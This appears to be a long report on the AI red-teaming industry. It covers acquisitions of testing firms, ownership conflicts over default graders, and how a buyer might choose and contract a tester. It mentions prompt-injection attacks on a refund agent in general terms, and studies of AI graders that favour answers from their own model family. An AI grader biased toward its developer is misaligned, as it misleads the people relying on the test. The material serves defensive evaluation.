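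Dreadnode was founded in 2023 and raised $14 million in early 2025, according to The Vanguard USA. Less than two years later, it agreed to sell to CrowdStrike for a reported $95 million. CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash and partly in shares that recipients get over time as they meet certain conditions. Buyers commonly use such terms to keep staff from leaving, which makes sense when much of what they are paying for is expertise.

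Stuart Battersby, co-founder of Chatterbox Labs, argued that safety should not become a proprietary black box, and said that joining Red Hat would bring Chatterbox's measurements to the open-source community. Whether that happens depends on how much of the testing software Red Hat publishes.

### The vendors still without an owner

Some of the best-known testing companies have raised money from investors instead of selling. None of the four below belongs to an AI developer, a security company or a software company.

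| Company | 2026 funding round | Led by | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | $40 million, May | Wing Venture Capital and Madrona | None published |
| Alice | $140 million, August | Apax Digital | $800 million, disputed |
| HiddenLayer | $100 million, September | Delta-v Capital | None published |
| Irregular | Sum not published; unfinished in September | Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital | $1.5 billion |

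Investors valued the whole of Irregular at $1.5 billion, which is not the sum raised. Globes reported on 23 September that the round was not yet final and that its size could still change. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, from November, mentions only the company's earlier round of $80 million. Irregular has 50 employees, so the valuation comes to $30 million each, about eight times the figure for Promptfoo in 2025. Investors are presumably paying for its access to unreleased models. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that its work for the large AI developers had expanded over the past year, despite the break-ins.

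Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, tests models for developers including Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) reports a valuation of $800 million, citing unnamed sources, and annual subscription income of nearly $100 million. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, calls the valuation disputed, so it is only a rough guide.

HiddenLayer has raised about $156 million in total. Its yearly subscription income grew more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars, and it gained more than 50 customers, SiliconANGLE reports. One customer, which HiddenLayer did not name, is an AI developer with more than 700 million weekly users.

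*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that the company had more than 20 customers in May and that 11 recent system cards, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, cite its work. This shows that AI developers use Gray Swan heavily, but not how much its tests influenced releases.

The three completed funding rounds total $280 million, while the only published price for a testing company bought in 2026 is the $95 million paid for Dreadnode. A founder with strong sales can therefore raise money without giving up control. Alice and HiddenLayer also have large subscription incomes, which many of the companies that sold probably lacked.

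Some of the vendors that have not been bought have taken investment from other technology companies. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, has invested in HiddenLayer twice. SentinelOne, which bought Prompt Security, took part in Alice's funding round, and the venture arm of the data company Snowflake invested in Gray Swan. A small stake does not give an investor control, but it can give the investor an early view of a company it may later want to buy.

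Most of the four also sell protection for live systems. Gray Swan's Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour in live systems and is trained partly on attacks from the company's public contests. HiddenLayer and Alice monitor live systems as well as testing them. A buyer who wants a tester with no filter to sell therefore can't rely on avoiding companies with a new owner, and may do better with a firm that sells only testing or with open-source tools run by its own staff.

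## What ownership by an AI developer does to independence

Since March 2026 the shop has been able to rent a model from OpenAI and test it with software that OpenAI also owns. OpenAI's ownership of the software matters more when the shop compares OpenAI's model with Google's, or shows the results to an insurer, than when it scans its own agent to repair it. In a repair scan, the shop wants to find the flaws, and OpenAI gains little by hiding a missing check on a card number.

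A tester can be independent in some ways and not in others. A buyer can check separately who pays the tester, who chooses the attacks, who grades the replies, who sees the findings, who may publish them and who can end the service.

### Who pays and who chooses the attacks

Most of Promptfoo's users pay nothing. According to Sacra, large companies pay a subscription for features such as shared dashboards and compliance reports, and can buy more probes than the free 10,000 a month. Because Promptfoo's income comes from the many companies that run the tests, no single customer is likely to have much influence over it. A firm such as Irregular, which works for a handful of AI developers, is more exposed to pressure from any one of them.

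OpenAI also earns a little whenever a scan uses its models as graders. Promptfoo's *OpenAI* page lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If the grader reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each of the shop's 600 probes, grading costs $3.60, or more if the model reasons at length first. If each of Promptfoo's 130,000 monthly users at the time of the sale paid for one such scan a month, OpenAI would take in about $5.6 million a year, which is too little for a company of its size to rig a default setting for the fees alone.

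Users choose what a scan covers but have less control over the attacks. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the plugins and strategies that run only on Promptfoo's servers. These include the tests the shop needs most, such as those for instructions hidden in outside content and for access to another customer's records. Two of the three default delivery methods also run only there.

OpenAI now controls the quality of many of the attacks. If its service wrote weaker attacks for applications built on OpenAI's models, a company testing such an application would see the weak prompts but not the instructions that produced them. Nobody has reported such a difference. The company could look for a difference by sending a saved set of attacks to two models, but this would not work for adaptive attacks, which the software writes during the scan.

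### The default grader

By default, Promptfoo grades red-team scans with an OpenAI model, probably GPT-6 Sol, although its *LLM Rubric* and the guide to the red-team grader still name GPT-5. Promptfoo uses the customer's OpenAI key for these scans if there is one and otherwise sends the work to its own service. For general checks outside red teaming, the default grader depends on the user's access keys, and *LLM Rubric* lists Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google key.

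Promptfoo already used an OpenAI model as its default grader when OpenAI was only a supplier; an old copy of its documentation names GPT-4. Now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a company that tests an OpenAI model without changing the default is using OpenAI's software and an OpenAI model to grade it.

Users can change the grader with a single command or for one test at a time, and can choose a model that runs on their own machines. But Promptfoo warns that if a test file names the target model in one particular setting, that model will grade itself in a red-team scan, even if the user has named a different grader elsewhere in the file.

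The documentation is also inconsistent about whether changing the grader changes the attacker too. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* describes the main red-team setting as controlling only the grading, but the page on red-team configuration states that it controls the attacks as well. So a customer who chooses Claude to get a grader from outside OpenAI may also get Claude as the attacker. Promptfoo recommends staying with OpenAI because Anthropic may disable accounts that generate attacks, which is sensible advice that also favours Promptfoo's owner.

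A biased grader would be hard to notice. Suppose two models each fail on 30% of probes, and the grader clears 95% of safe replies from both. It catches 90% of the rival's failures but only 80% of OpenAI's. The report would show failure rates of 30.5% for the rival and 27.5% for OpenAI's model. With 600 probes each, a gap of at least three points would appear by chance about one time in four even if the grader treated both models equally. Only a person who labelled many replies from each model could find the bias.

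### Who sees the findings

If a user has no OpenAI key, Promptfoo's servers receive the application's description, the settings and the user's email address, as well as each attack, the target's reply and the criteria for grading. If the user has a key, the material goes to OpenAI through the user's own account. Before OpenAI bought Promptfoo, users without a key were sending this material to a separate start-up, but now it goes to OpenAI in both cases.

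If a customer's agent runs on Google's Gemini, each graded probe contains an attack, Gemini's reply and a verdict on whether the attack worked. Across thousands of customers, these records would show which attacks work against OpenAI's rivals in real products before anyone published them. OpenAI could use the records to train its own models or advise its sales staff. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

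Promptfoo updated its *Privacy Notice* on 13 March 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its purchase of the company. The notice allows Promptfoo to disclose personal information to other companies in its group and to a buyer. It covers consumers' personal information but not data that Promptfoo handles for business customers, so those customers' protection depends on their own contracts.

A user can keep the findings away from OpenAI by choosing other companies' models, or local ones, for every step. That means giving up the tests that run only on Promptfoo's servers, including the one for hidden instructions. Promptfoo points out that switching off remote generation does not isolate the software from the network. The paid on-premises version runs every plugin inside the customer's network and sends nothing out. It is the best option for a bank, but a small company is unlikely to buy it.

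### Publishing results and ending the service

The MIT licence does not stop users from publishing what Promptfoo finds, but customers of OpenAI's managed Red Teaming service need OpenAI's written permission to use it to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code. The rule stops customers from using the service to look for flaws in software they have no right to test. It also means that a customer who finds a vulnerability in a supplier's code must ask OpenAI before reporting it, and the supplier could be one of OpenAI's partners or rivals. The rule mentions only code, so it is unclear whether it covers a supplier's model.

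OpenAI can also limit or end parts of the service, as it did when it scheduled the end of its own Evals product. Promptfoo's usage limits apply even to people who use their own models, so OpenAI could make the free tool much less useful by lowering them. A programmer could probably remove the limits from a copy of the code, but the copy would still depend on Promptfoo's servers for the remote tests.

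The position of paying customers is less clear, because OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, do not mention Promptfoo by name. A company with the on-premises version may not know whether the terms apply to it. If they do, its licence ends with the agreement or on written notice, and it must then delete every copy of the software. Open-source components would keep their own licences.

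### The case for ownership

One argument for ownership is access, which Webster and D'Angelo gave as a reason for selling. An outside tester who finds that a certain wording triggers a refund can only report it. A team inside the developer could find out why the wording works and help retrain the model against similar attacks. The release of GPT-6 Astra offers some support, since OpenAI's own staff found jailbreaks that four outside firms missed. But a developer can also give such access to a tester it doesn't own, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes and internal policies.

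The owners also argue that they bring more resources. Sacra points out that Promptfoo's costs rise with use because each generated attack and each verdict needs computing power. A start-up that gives away 10,000 probes a month has to pay for them with money from investors or large customers. OpenAI can absorb the cost and may be able to offer more.

OpenAI's own argument is that testing comes built into Frontier, its platform for business agents. This is the strongest of the four arguments, because companies without a slightly biased test would usually have no test at all. Suppose 1,000 companies build agents that each have one serious fault. If 100 of them buy a separate tool that finds 80% of such faults, 80 faults are found. A built-in test that finds only 50% but runs for every company finds 500. The benefit would shrink if companies that now pay for a stronger test dropped it because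 the built-in one seemed good enough.

The last argument is that Promptfoo's code is open, so anyone can check it for signs of bias, or copy it and carry on without OpenAI. Zane Lackey of Andreessen Horowitz, one of Promptfoo's investors, credits the team with earning developers' trust by building in the open. This openness is a safeguard for the parts of the tool that run on the user's machine, but the service that writes many of the attacks is not open in this way.

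### The case against

Critics' first worry is that Promptfoo will neglect other companies' models, but so far it has kept adding them. Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The default graders for general checks show one faint sign of uneven treatment. The OpenAI default is now GPT-6 Sol, while the listed Google default is still Gemini 2.5 Pro, several versions behind. The list that gives the Google default also shows the old OpenAI default, so the page may be out of date.

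Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a trust problem. Promptfoo still works with rivals' models, but a company that uses models from several developers has a reason to prefer a tester outside any developer's platform. Sacra suggests Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security as neutral alternatives. But in 2025, before OpenAI bought Promptfoo, Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI and Zscaler had bought SPLX. Both buyers sell security products, so they have no reason to favour one developer's model over another's, but they do gain when test results alarm a customer.

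Leaving Promptfoo may also be hard, despite its open licence. Langfuse, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, encourages Promptfoo's users to move their quality tests to its product but keep Promptfoo for red teaming, for which Langfuse has no equivalent. As a competitor, Langfuse has little reason to exaggerate that gap. The free tools garak and PyRIT could replace some of Promptfoo's functions, but a customer would have to rebuild its tests.

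A copy of the code also needs people to maintain it, because without updates it soon lacks the latest attacks and support for the newest models. One copy of the repository outside Promptfoo's own account had 8,699 commits in August 2026, only about 200 fewer than the original had in mid-June.

Some of these harms have already happened, at least in part, and others are only possible.

| Harm | What has happened by early December 2026 |
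|---|---|
| Neglect of rivals' models | No clear case; Promptfoo still adds them |
| OpenAI sees findings about rivals | Findings reach OpenAI's servers by default; no known misuse |
| Defaults that favour OpenAI | OpenAI's models grade by default, as they did before the purchase; nobody has published a measurement of bias |
| The owner closes a testing service | OpenAI scheduled the end of Evals; Promptfoo is still running |
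| A copy of the code that lacks staff | Copies exist; nobody has yet had to rely on one |
| Customers leave because they distrust the owner | Sacra expects some to leave Promptfoo; large customers left Scale AI |

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI is the closest precedent. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as the first outside company authorised to assess AI models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI said developers of any size could volunteer to have their models tested once, then decide whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

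In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Scale's largest customers were looking for alternatives. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cites five people who knew of Google's plan to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave.

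OpenAI's departure from Scale is less clear evidence. Fortune (2025) quotes its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as arguing that companies should not "ice each other out" whenever someone buys a supplier, because that would slow innovation. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that this had begun before Meta's deal (Metz 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Friar's argument now suits OpenAI, since it would like Anthropic's engineers to keep using Promptfoo.

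These customers were buying training data, Scale's main business, and the reports mention no complaint about its evaluations. They feared that Meta would learn their research priorities from the data and prototypes they gave Scale, and they reacted without proof that Meta had seen anything. A list of a model's weak points is at least as sensitive, so Promptfoo's largest customers could well react the same way if they run unreleased models through its servers. Most of Promptfoo's users test finished applications and have less to lose.

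Governments were less concerned. In October 2025, four months after Meta bought its stake, Scale AI signed an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation (Scale AI, 2025). An institute that runs its own checks may feel it can manage the conflict of interest, and it has no product plans for Meta to copy.

### What research on auditors and rating agencies measured

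No study has yet measured how ownership changes the results of AI red teaming, but economists have measured how ownership and payment affect much older kinds of examiner.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than Standard & Poor's and Fitch did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had large investments. The borrower usually pays all three agencies, so the fee alone cannot explain the gap.

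The gap was almost half a notch (one notch is one step on the rating scale) across more than 900 new bonds, according to InsuranceNewsNet. The researchers estimated that this saved a borrower almost half a million dollars a year per bond. They found no such favouritism before Moody's became a public company and the two investors took their stakes. In an earlier version of the study, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), the favouritism also grew with the size and length of the investment. Moody's also took an average of 71 days longer than Standard & Poor's to downgrade such bonds, according to the Financial Times.

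Moody's denied that ownership affected its ratings. Rajgopal accepted that the study does not prove that analysts deliberately favoured anyone, but told Emory Business that there was "a lot of statistical smoke". The analysts may have shown favour without realising it.

OpenAI's tie to Promptfoo is closer than the one at Moody's, because OpenAI owns the whole company and makes some of the models that Promptfoo's users test. But anyone who checks for bias should find it more easily in Promptfoo's results, because users can read every reply and overrule the grader, while an investor cannot easily repeat a rating agency's work.

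Payment also has measurable effects on independence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For two years, at some of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had a second team remeasure a sample of the plants. In the second year they also tied the fee to accuracy.

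Under the new system auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants also cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, and the repeat measurements may have mattered just as much.

A buyer of AI tests can check whether a vendor's past results mostly fall just below each client's release threshold. This pattern is a warning sign, since either the clients fixed just enough faults to pass or the vendor adjusted its grading.

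A client can also get a flattering result when every tester is honest. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes rating shopping, in which a company approaches several agencies and does business with the one that offers the best rating. Suppose three honest testers each send 600 probes to an AI system with a true failure rate of 8%. Their results will differ by a percentage point or so by chance, and the lowest of the three will average about 7%. Differences in the testers' attacks and graders can change a result much more than chance does. A developer that published only the most favorable report could therefore make its system look considerably safer than it is.

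### Vendors without an owner

Specialist vendors that no AI developer owns can still depend on AI developers for their income. A vendor with four equal customers could lose a quarter of its revenue by upsetting one, while a vendor with 1,000 small customers risks little revenue by being frank with any of them. Irregular is closer to the first kind. After the break-ins of 2026, it waited for its customers to comment publicly before it published its own account.

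AI developers and the companies that test their systems often share investors. Thrive Capital, one of the two firms leading Irregular's latest funding round, also led OpenAI's large round in 2024. An investor with money in both companies would lose more from a damaging report about OpenAI than it would gain from Irregular's reputation for toughness. This could influence Irregular's testing even if Thrive gave no instructions, because Irregular's managers know who their investors are. There is no public sign that the shared ownership has changed a test.

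Gray Swan has a more direct connection. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded the company, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release. Gray Swan has since tested OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra. Founders normally keep shares, so Kolter may well profit when OpenAI hires Gray Swan and then help oversee a release that Gray Swan's results support.

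Nothing suggests that Kolter has influenced either decision, and there is good reason to have him on the board, since few directors of any company know as much about jailbreaks. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by keeping him out of decisions about hiring Gray Swan, but Gray Swan's staff would still report faults to a company whose board includes one of their founders. Gray Swan funds its public Frontier Hazard Tracker itself, so no developer pays for that work.

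Ownership by an AI developer is one conflict of interest among several, and it is at least easy to see. Promptfoo is more independent than Irregular in who pays for its work, but less independent in who sees the findings and who can end the service. For a company that tests its own agent and can read the agent's replies, Promptfoo may be independent enough under OpenAI's ownership. It is a poor choice as the only tool for comparing OpenAI's model with a competitor's.

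### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to accredit auditors through an official body that would check testers' methods and could withdraw its approval. Buyers would no longer need to judge each vendor's competence. The main objection is that there is no settled method to check against yet, since two reasonable graders can disagree on more than half the replies in a category. Accreditation also does little about conflicts of interest. American regulators, for example, officially recognized Moody's throughout the years that Kedia and colleagues studied. An accreditation body could help more by making testers disclose how much of their income comes from each client and the measured error rates of their graders.

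Under pooled funding, developers would contribute to a common fund, and its managers would choose the testers and set the fees, much as in Gujarat. A developer could no longer reward a lenient tester or drop a harsh one. But frontier developers are unlikely to give an unreleased model to a firm they didn't choose, and the 2026 break-ins gave them a better argument for refusing. The fund's managers could also become a target for lobbying. As a compromise, developers could be allowed to reject a limited number of testers on published security grounds. Without a law requiring it, any developer could decline to contribute.

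Outside researchers could do some of this work if they had legal protection. Developers' terms often forbid attacks on their systems, and a researcher who tests a model thoroughly risks losing their account, a risk Promptfoo warns about in Anthropic's case. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith and report faults privately before publishing them. Developers would not choose or pay these researchers. But criminals can claim to be researchers, and a developer watching its traffic cannot easily tell them apart. Registering researchers would help, but it would give someone the power to decide who counts as one. Even with protection, outsiders would usually see only the public version of a model, so they could not replace testers who have deeper access before release.

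Government testers do not depend on fees from developers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as giving governments an evidence-based understanding of how safe AI systems are. The institute still depends on developers for access, and Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release. Government testers can also make serious mistakes, as the institute did with its open internet connection.

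An election can change a public tester's priorities, much as a takeover can change a private tester's. The US AI Safety Institute was set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and NIST (2024) linked its testing to that order and to developers' voluntary promises. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

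Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, proposes that outside companies build and run the tests and give the findings to government experts to interpret. Scale would be an obvious candidate for the work, so it has an interest in the proposal. The plan would still fix one weakness, because the developer would no longer be the only one to see the results before release. It would not settle who pays for the tests, and Scale could still end up testing Meta's rivals.

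## Choosing a tester and writing the contract

A buyer should decide what a test is for before talking to vendors, because the purpose determines how independent the tester has to be.

### What the test is for

If the shop wants to find and repair faults in its refund agent, it can use almost any tester, because its staff will check each finding against the agent's trace. Even a tool with a biased owner is useful if it finds faults that other tools miss.

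The person in the company whose launch depends on a scan should not choose the attacks, adjust the grader or decide which flags are false alarms. Who owns the software matters less, as long as the company sets the attacks, grader and thresholds before the scan.

A client that wants to convince an outsider, such as an insurer, a regulator or a large customer, needs a third-party tester. The outsider should agree the scope in advance and receive every report the client commissioned, so that the client cannot show only the most favourable one. A buyer choosing between several companies' models also needs a tester that none of those companies owns.

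The tester's methods must also fit the threat. CSET's *AI red teaming design* gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but could make staff suspicious and spoil a test of whether someone can talk their way in. If the methods don't match the bank's priorities, the bank gets a false sense of security. Similarly, a tool that only types jailbreaks into a chat window won't show whether the shop's agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. The shop should give vendors its threat list and ask how they would test each item.

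### Five kinds of tester

| Option | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free tool run in-house | Finding faults, and small tests on every change | Staff do the setup and review, and an outsider may not accept the result |
| Tool owned by the model's supplier | Finding faults in an application built on that supplier's model | The supplier may see the findings, and comparisons with rivals are suspect |
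| Tool bundled with a security suite | Regular scans at a company that already has the suite | The seller profits from alarming results and may neglect customers outside the suite |
| Specialist vendor with no corporate owner | Release gates, comparisons and evidence for outsiders | It may depend on a few large clients, or get bought |
| Human red team | Attacks with several steps, and agents that move money | It costs more, and results vary with the people |

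Free tools may not be independent of AI developers. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, NVIDIA publishes garak and Microsoft publishes PyRIT, and all three companies train their own models. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is an exception. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* shows that Inspect lets the tester set the attacks, the grader and the number of repeats for each test. This gives the tester a lot of control but requires a programmer.

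OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is the most directly useful published guidance for choosing a vendor. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include conversations the vendor can reproduce, custom tests that find something new, and a person who verifies every severe finding. Bad signs include a stock library of jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that cover only the agent's text and not its tool calls. OWASP also tells buyers to reject scores if the vendor can't explain how it calculates severity.

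usd (2026), a German security firm, thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and divides systems too crudely into simple and advanced. The firm sells manual tests, so it benefits from the first criticism. The second is right about agents like the shop's. A program that answers customers' emails sounds simple, but this one can pay out money.

### A trial with planted faults

Vendors' own figures are a poor basis for choosing between them. *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of 15 scanners for ordinary program code, notes that several vendors publish benchmarks of their own tools under conditions they control, and that most benchmarks don't measure false alarms. It cites a report in which 99.5% of alarms of one kind about Python web applications were false. A buyer can get better evidence in a week by planting known faults in a copy of its own application, a method software engineers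 have used since the 1970s.

On Monday, an engineer who will not run the tools makes four copies of the shop's agent, with invented customers and no real money, and plants five faults in each. Spreading the faults across copies stops one large fault from hiding the rest. In one copy, the refund tool accepts any card number. In another, the agent reveals a stranger's address if the order number is one digit off. A third follows instructions in delivery notes. The engineer writes an attack for each fault and checks that it works, so that no tool is marked down for missing a fault that nobody can exploit.

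On Tuesday, a colleague who hasn't seen the list sets up two tools with the same description of the agent and the same limit on probes. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which compares scanners on prompt injections planted in add-ons for agents, suggests two refinements. The researchers used the same language model in every scanner that needed one, so a better model wouldn't make a worse tool look good. They also sent the other scanners' requests through a program that recorded each one's use and cost.

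The scans run on Wednesday. On Thursday a person matches the findings to the planted faults. In *SkillSecurer*, software did this matching, and reviewers agreed with it in only 52 of the 64 cases they checked (81%), so the shop should not automate this step. On Friday the shop compares the tools and repeats any attack whose result is in doubt.

Suppose Tool A is free, and four scans of 600 probes cost $43 in tokens at the prices assumed earlier. Tool B costs $600 a month with tokens included. A reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each finding.

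| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Planted faults that only this tool found | 6 | 3 |
| Real faults that nobody planted | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 30 | 6 |
| Review time | 12.5 hours | 5.25 hours |
| Total cost | $793 | $915 |

The two tools found eight of the same planted faults, so together they found 14 + 11 − 8 = 17 and missed three. Tool A's lead is weak evidence that it is better. Tool A alone found six faults and Tool B alone found three, and two equally good tools would split nine faults at least that unevenly about half the time. The shop should look at which faults each tool found. If the three that only Tool B found are all hidden instructions that trigger refunds, Tool B may be the better choice despite its lower total. Review accounts for almost all of the free tool's cost, so reducing false alarms would save more than switching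 to a cheaper model.

A third tool might not find the three faults that both missed. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that nine scanners together missed 27 (13.9%) of 194 passwords and keys exposed in live web applications. Only manual analysis found those 27. The shop should work out what the three faults have in common and give that kind of problem to a human tester.

### Estimating what both tools missed

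The overlap between the tools also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch and mark some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software, called the Lincoln index:

estimated total = (faults A found × faults B found) / faults both found

Suppose one tool found six unplanted faults and the other found four, with three in common. The estimated total is 6 × 4 / 3 = 8. Together the tools found seven, so about one remains. If they had shared two faults, the estimate would be 12, with four still to find. With such small numbers, the method gives only a rough guide.

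*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects that the method assumes the two searches are independent, which automated tools often are not. It can also be unclear whether two failures come from the same fault. The shop can use the planted faults to check for independence, because it knows how many there are. For them the formula gives 14 × 11 / 8 ≈ 19, close to the true total of 20. If both tools had relied on the same published attacks, they might have found ten of the same planted faults. The formula would then give about 15, the number they had found between them, although five more remained. If the formula fails on the planted faults, the shop should ignore its estimate for the unplanted ones.

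Even a careful trial probably overstates how well the tools work, because an engineer can only plant faults that someone has thought of. A tool that finds 70% of planted faults may well find a smaller share of the others.

### Graders that favour their own family

A language model used as a grader may favour replies from models by the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families judge pairs of answers written by models in those families, for a total of 9,312 judgements. Each family's answers got more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though no model judged its own answers. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

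Even with detailed criteria, an AI grader may favor answers from its own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight anonymous answers to medical questions against five written criteria. Models placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than models from other families did.

Other results are less consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT and Claude models but not in Llama or Mistral models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a grader's own model family when GPT and Gemini models graded explanations of how models work. All four studies measured judgements of quality, which depend much more on taste than deciding whether a refund went to the wrong card. The evidence for security tests is therefore indirect, but using a grader from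 another supplier costs little, so the shop should do it.

If the shop tests one application, the grader should come from a different supplier than the application's model. If it compares models from two suppliers, it should use the same grader for both, from a third supplier. Where a rule that checks the refund log can do the grading, it is better still, because it doesn't belong to any model family.

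Two graders can also check each other. The researchers who used GPT and Gemini as judges kept the lower of the two scores for each explanation. A red-team test could similarly count a reply as a failure if either grader flags it, which makes it harder to miss a problem because one grader is lenient. This also adds false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and their mistakes are unrelated, 600 safe replies would produce about 58 flags, compared with 30 from a single grader.

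The graders should come from different model families, because agreement between related models is not independent verification, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out. Adding graders and having them vote may not help. When Erez and colleagues had three language models vote, the panel matched their referee 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the best single model.

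The shop can switch the grader to a model on its own machine and still use Promptfoo's remote service to write the attacks. Promptfoo says grading works well with a local model.

### A private test set

A grader from another supplier does not help if the attacks are weak. The shop should write about 100 attacks of its own, keep them off any vendor's platform, and run them alongside the vendor's scan. If the agent fails on 1% of the vendor's attacks and 8% of the shop's, the vendor's attacks are probably old or too general.

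The attacks will not stay completely private. If the shop rents its model, the supplier's servers receive every attack the shop sends, even if the contract forbids training on them. The shop should write new attacks regularly, perhaps replacing a third of the set each year, and keep the retired ones to check that old faults have not returned.

### What the contract should say

Seven contract terms deal with problems that have occurred in this market or could easily follow from a takeover. The time limits are suggestions.

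| Term | What to require | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Change of ownership | Prompt notice of a sale, six months of continued service, and a right to leave with a refund | The tool closes, or passes to a company the buyer distrusts, halfway through a project |
| Export | Every attack, reply, trace and verdict in an open format after each scan | The buyer loses the tests it needs to check old faults |
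| Use of findings | Use only for this customer, with no transfer to AI developers or new owners without consent | A developer learns where its rivals' models fail |
| Publication | A right to show anyone the full report, and to report faults to the makers of the affected software | Gagging, or a summary that leaves out bad results |
| Incidents | Notice within 48 hours, including faults that the tester later finds in past tests | The buyer hears about a problem weeks late |
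| Isolation | A log from each run showing that attempts to reach the outside failed | The test attacks a stranger's systems |
| Versions | Named versions of the target, attacks and grader, with notice of changes | The score moves although the product has not changed |

The contract should cover ownership and data export together, because a vendor may close its platform after joining another company. On 13 August 2025, Humanloop (2025) told customers that after joining Anthropic it would close its platform on 8 September, which gave them 26 days to export their data before losing access permanently. It had already stopped billing and offered refunds to customers on yearly plans, but a refund doesn't replace a company's test history. Open formats help only partly, since a customer who moves from Promptfoo to Langfuse, for example, cannot transfer past results. The buyer should therefore export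 its results after every scan and keep them in a form that people can read without the vendor's software.

Forrester advises asking a vendor that has been taken over which features are available now, whether the product will be bundled or sold separately, and what will happen to support and pricing. Buyers are better off getting the answers written into the contract before they sign, while they can still walk away.

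GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from the US government's purchasing agency, has a good definition of "government data" to copy into the terms on use of findings. It covers everything the government puts into an AI system and everything that comes out, including logs, metadata and analyses derived from them, but not purely technical data such as token counts. A testing contract needs a definition this broad because a vendor could otherwise delete the replies from a customer's system and still keep a list of the attacks that worked.

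Version numbers matter even for free tools, because two scans called "a full garak run" can run different sets of attacks. AppSec Santa's *Garak vs Promptfoo* counts more than 120 attack modules in garak and warns that the number changes from month to month. NVIDIA now lists more than 190.

### Paying the tester

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) advises public buyers to prefer a short first term, make renewals depend on results, and pay for outcomes. Its warning signs include terms of five years or more with no exit option, automatic renewals in the small print, and vendor ownership of the buyer's data. Most of this applies to testers, but paying them for outcomes can create bad incentives. A bonus when the product passes gives the tester a reason to be lenient, while a fee per fault encourages it to report trivial faults. A fixed fee is safer,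 with renewal depending on how many planted faults the tester finds and how many false alarms it raises. The buyer can plant a few new faults before each scan without telling the vendor which ones.

### A small firm on one supplier's models

The shop uses OpenAI's models and wants to repair its agent, so Promptfoo is a reasonable choice. The shop should use rules to check payments, a model from another supplier to check replies, and its own private attacks. It should also hire a human tester before launch and after any change to what the agent can pay out.

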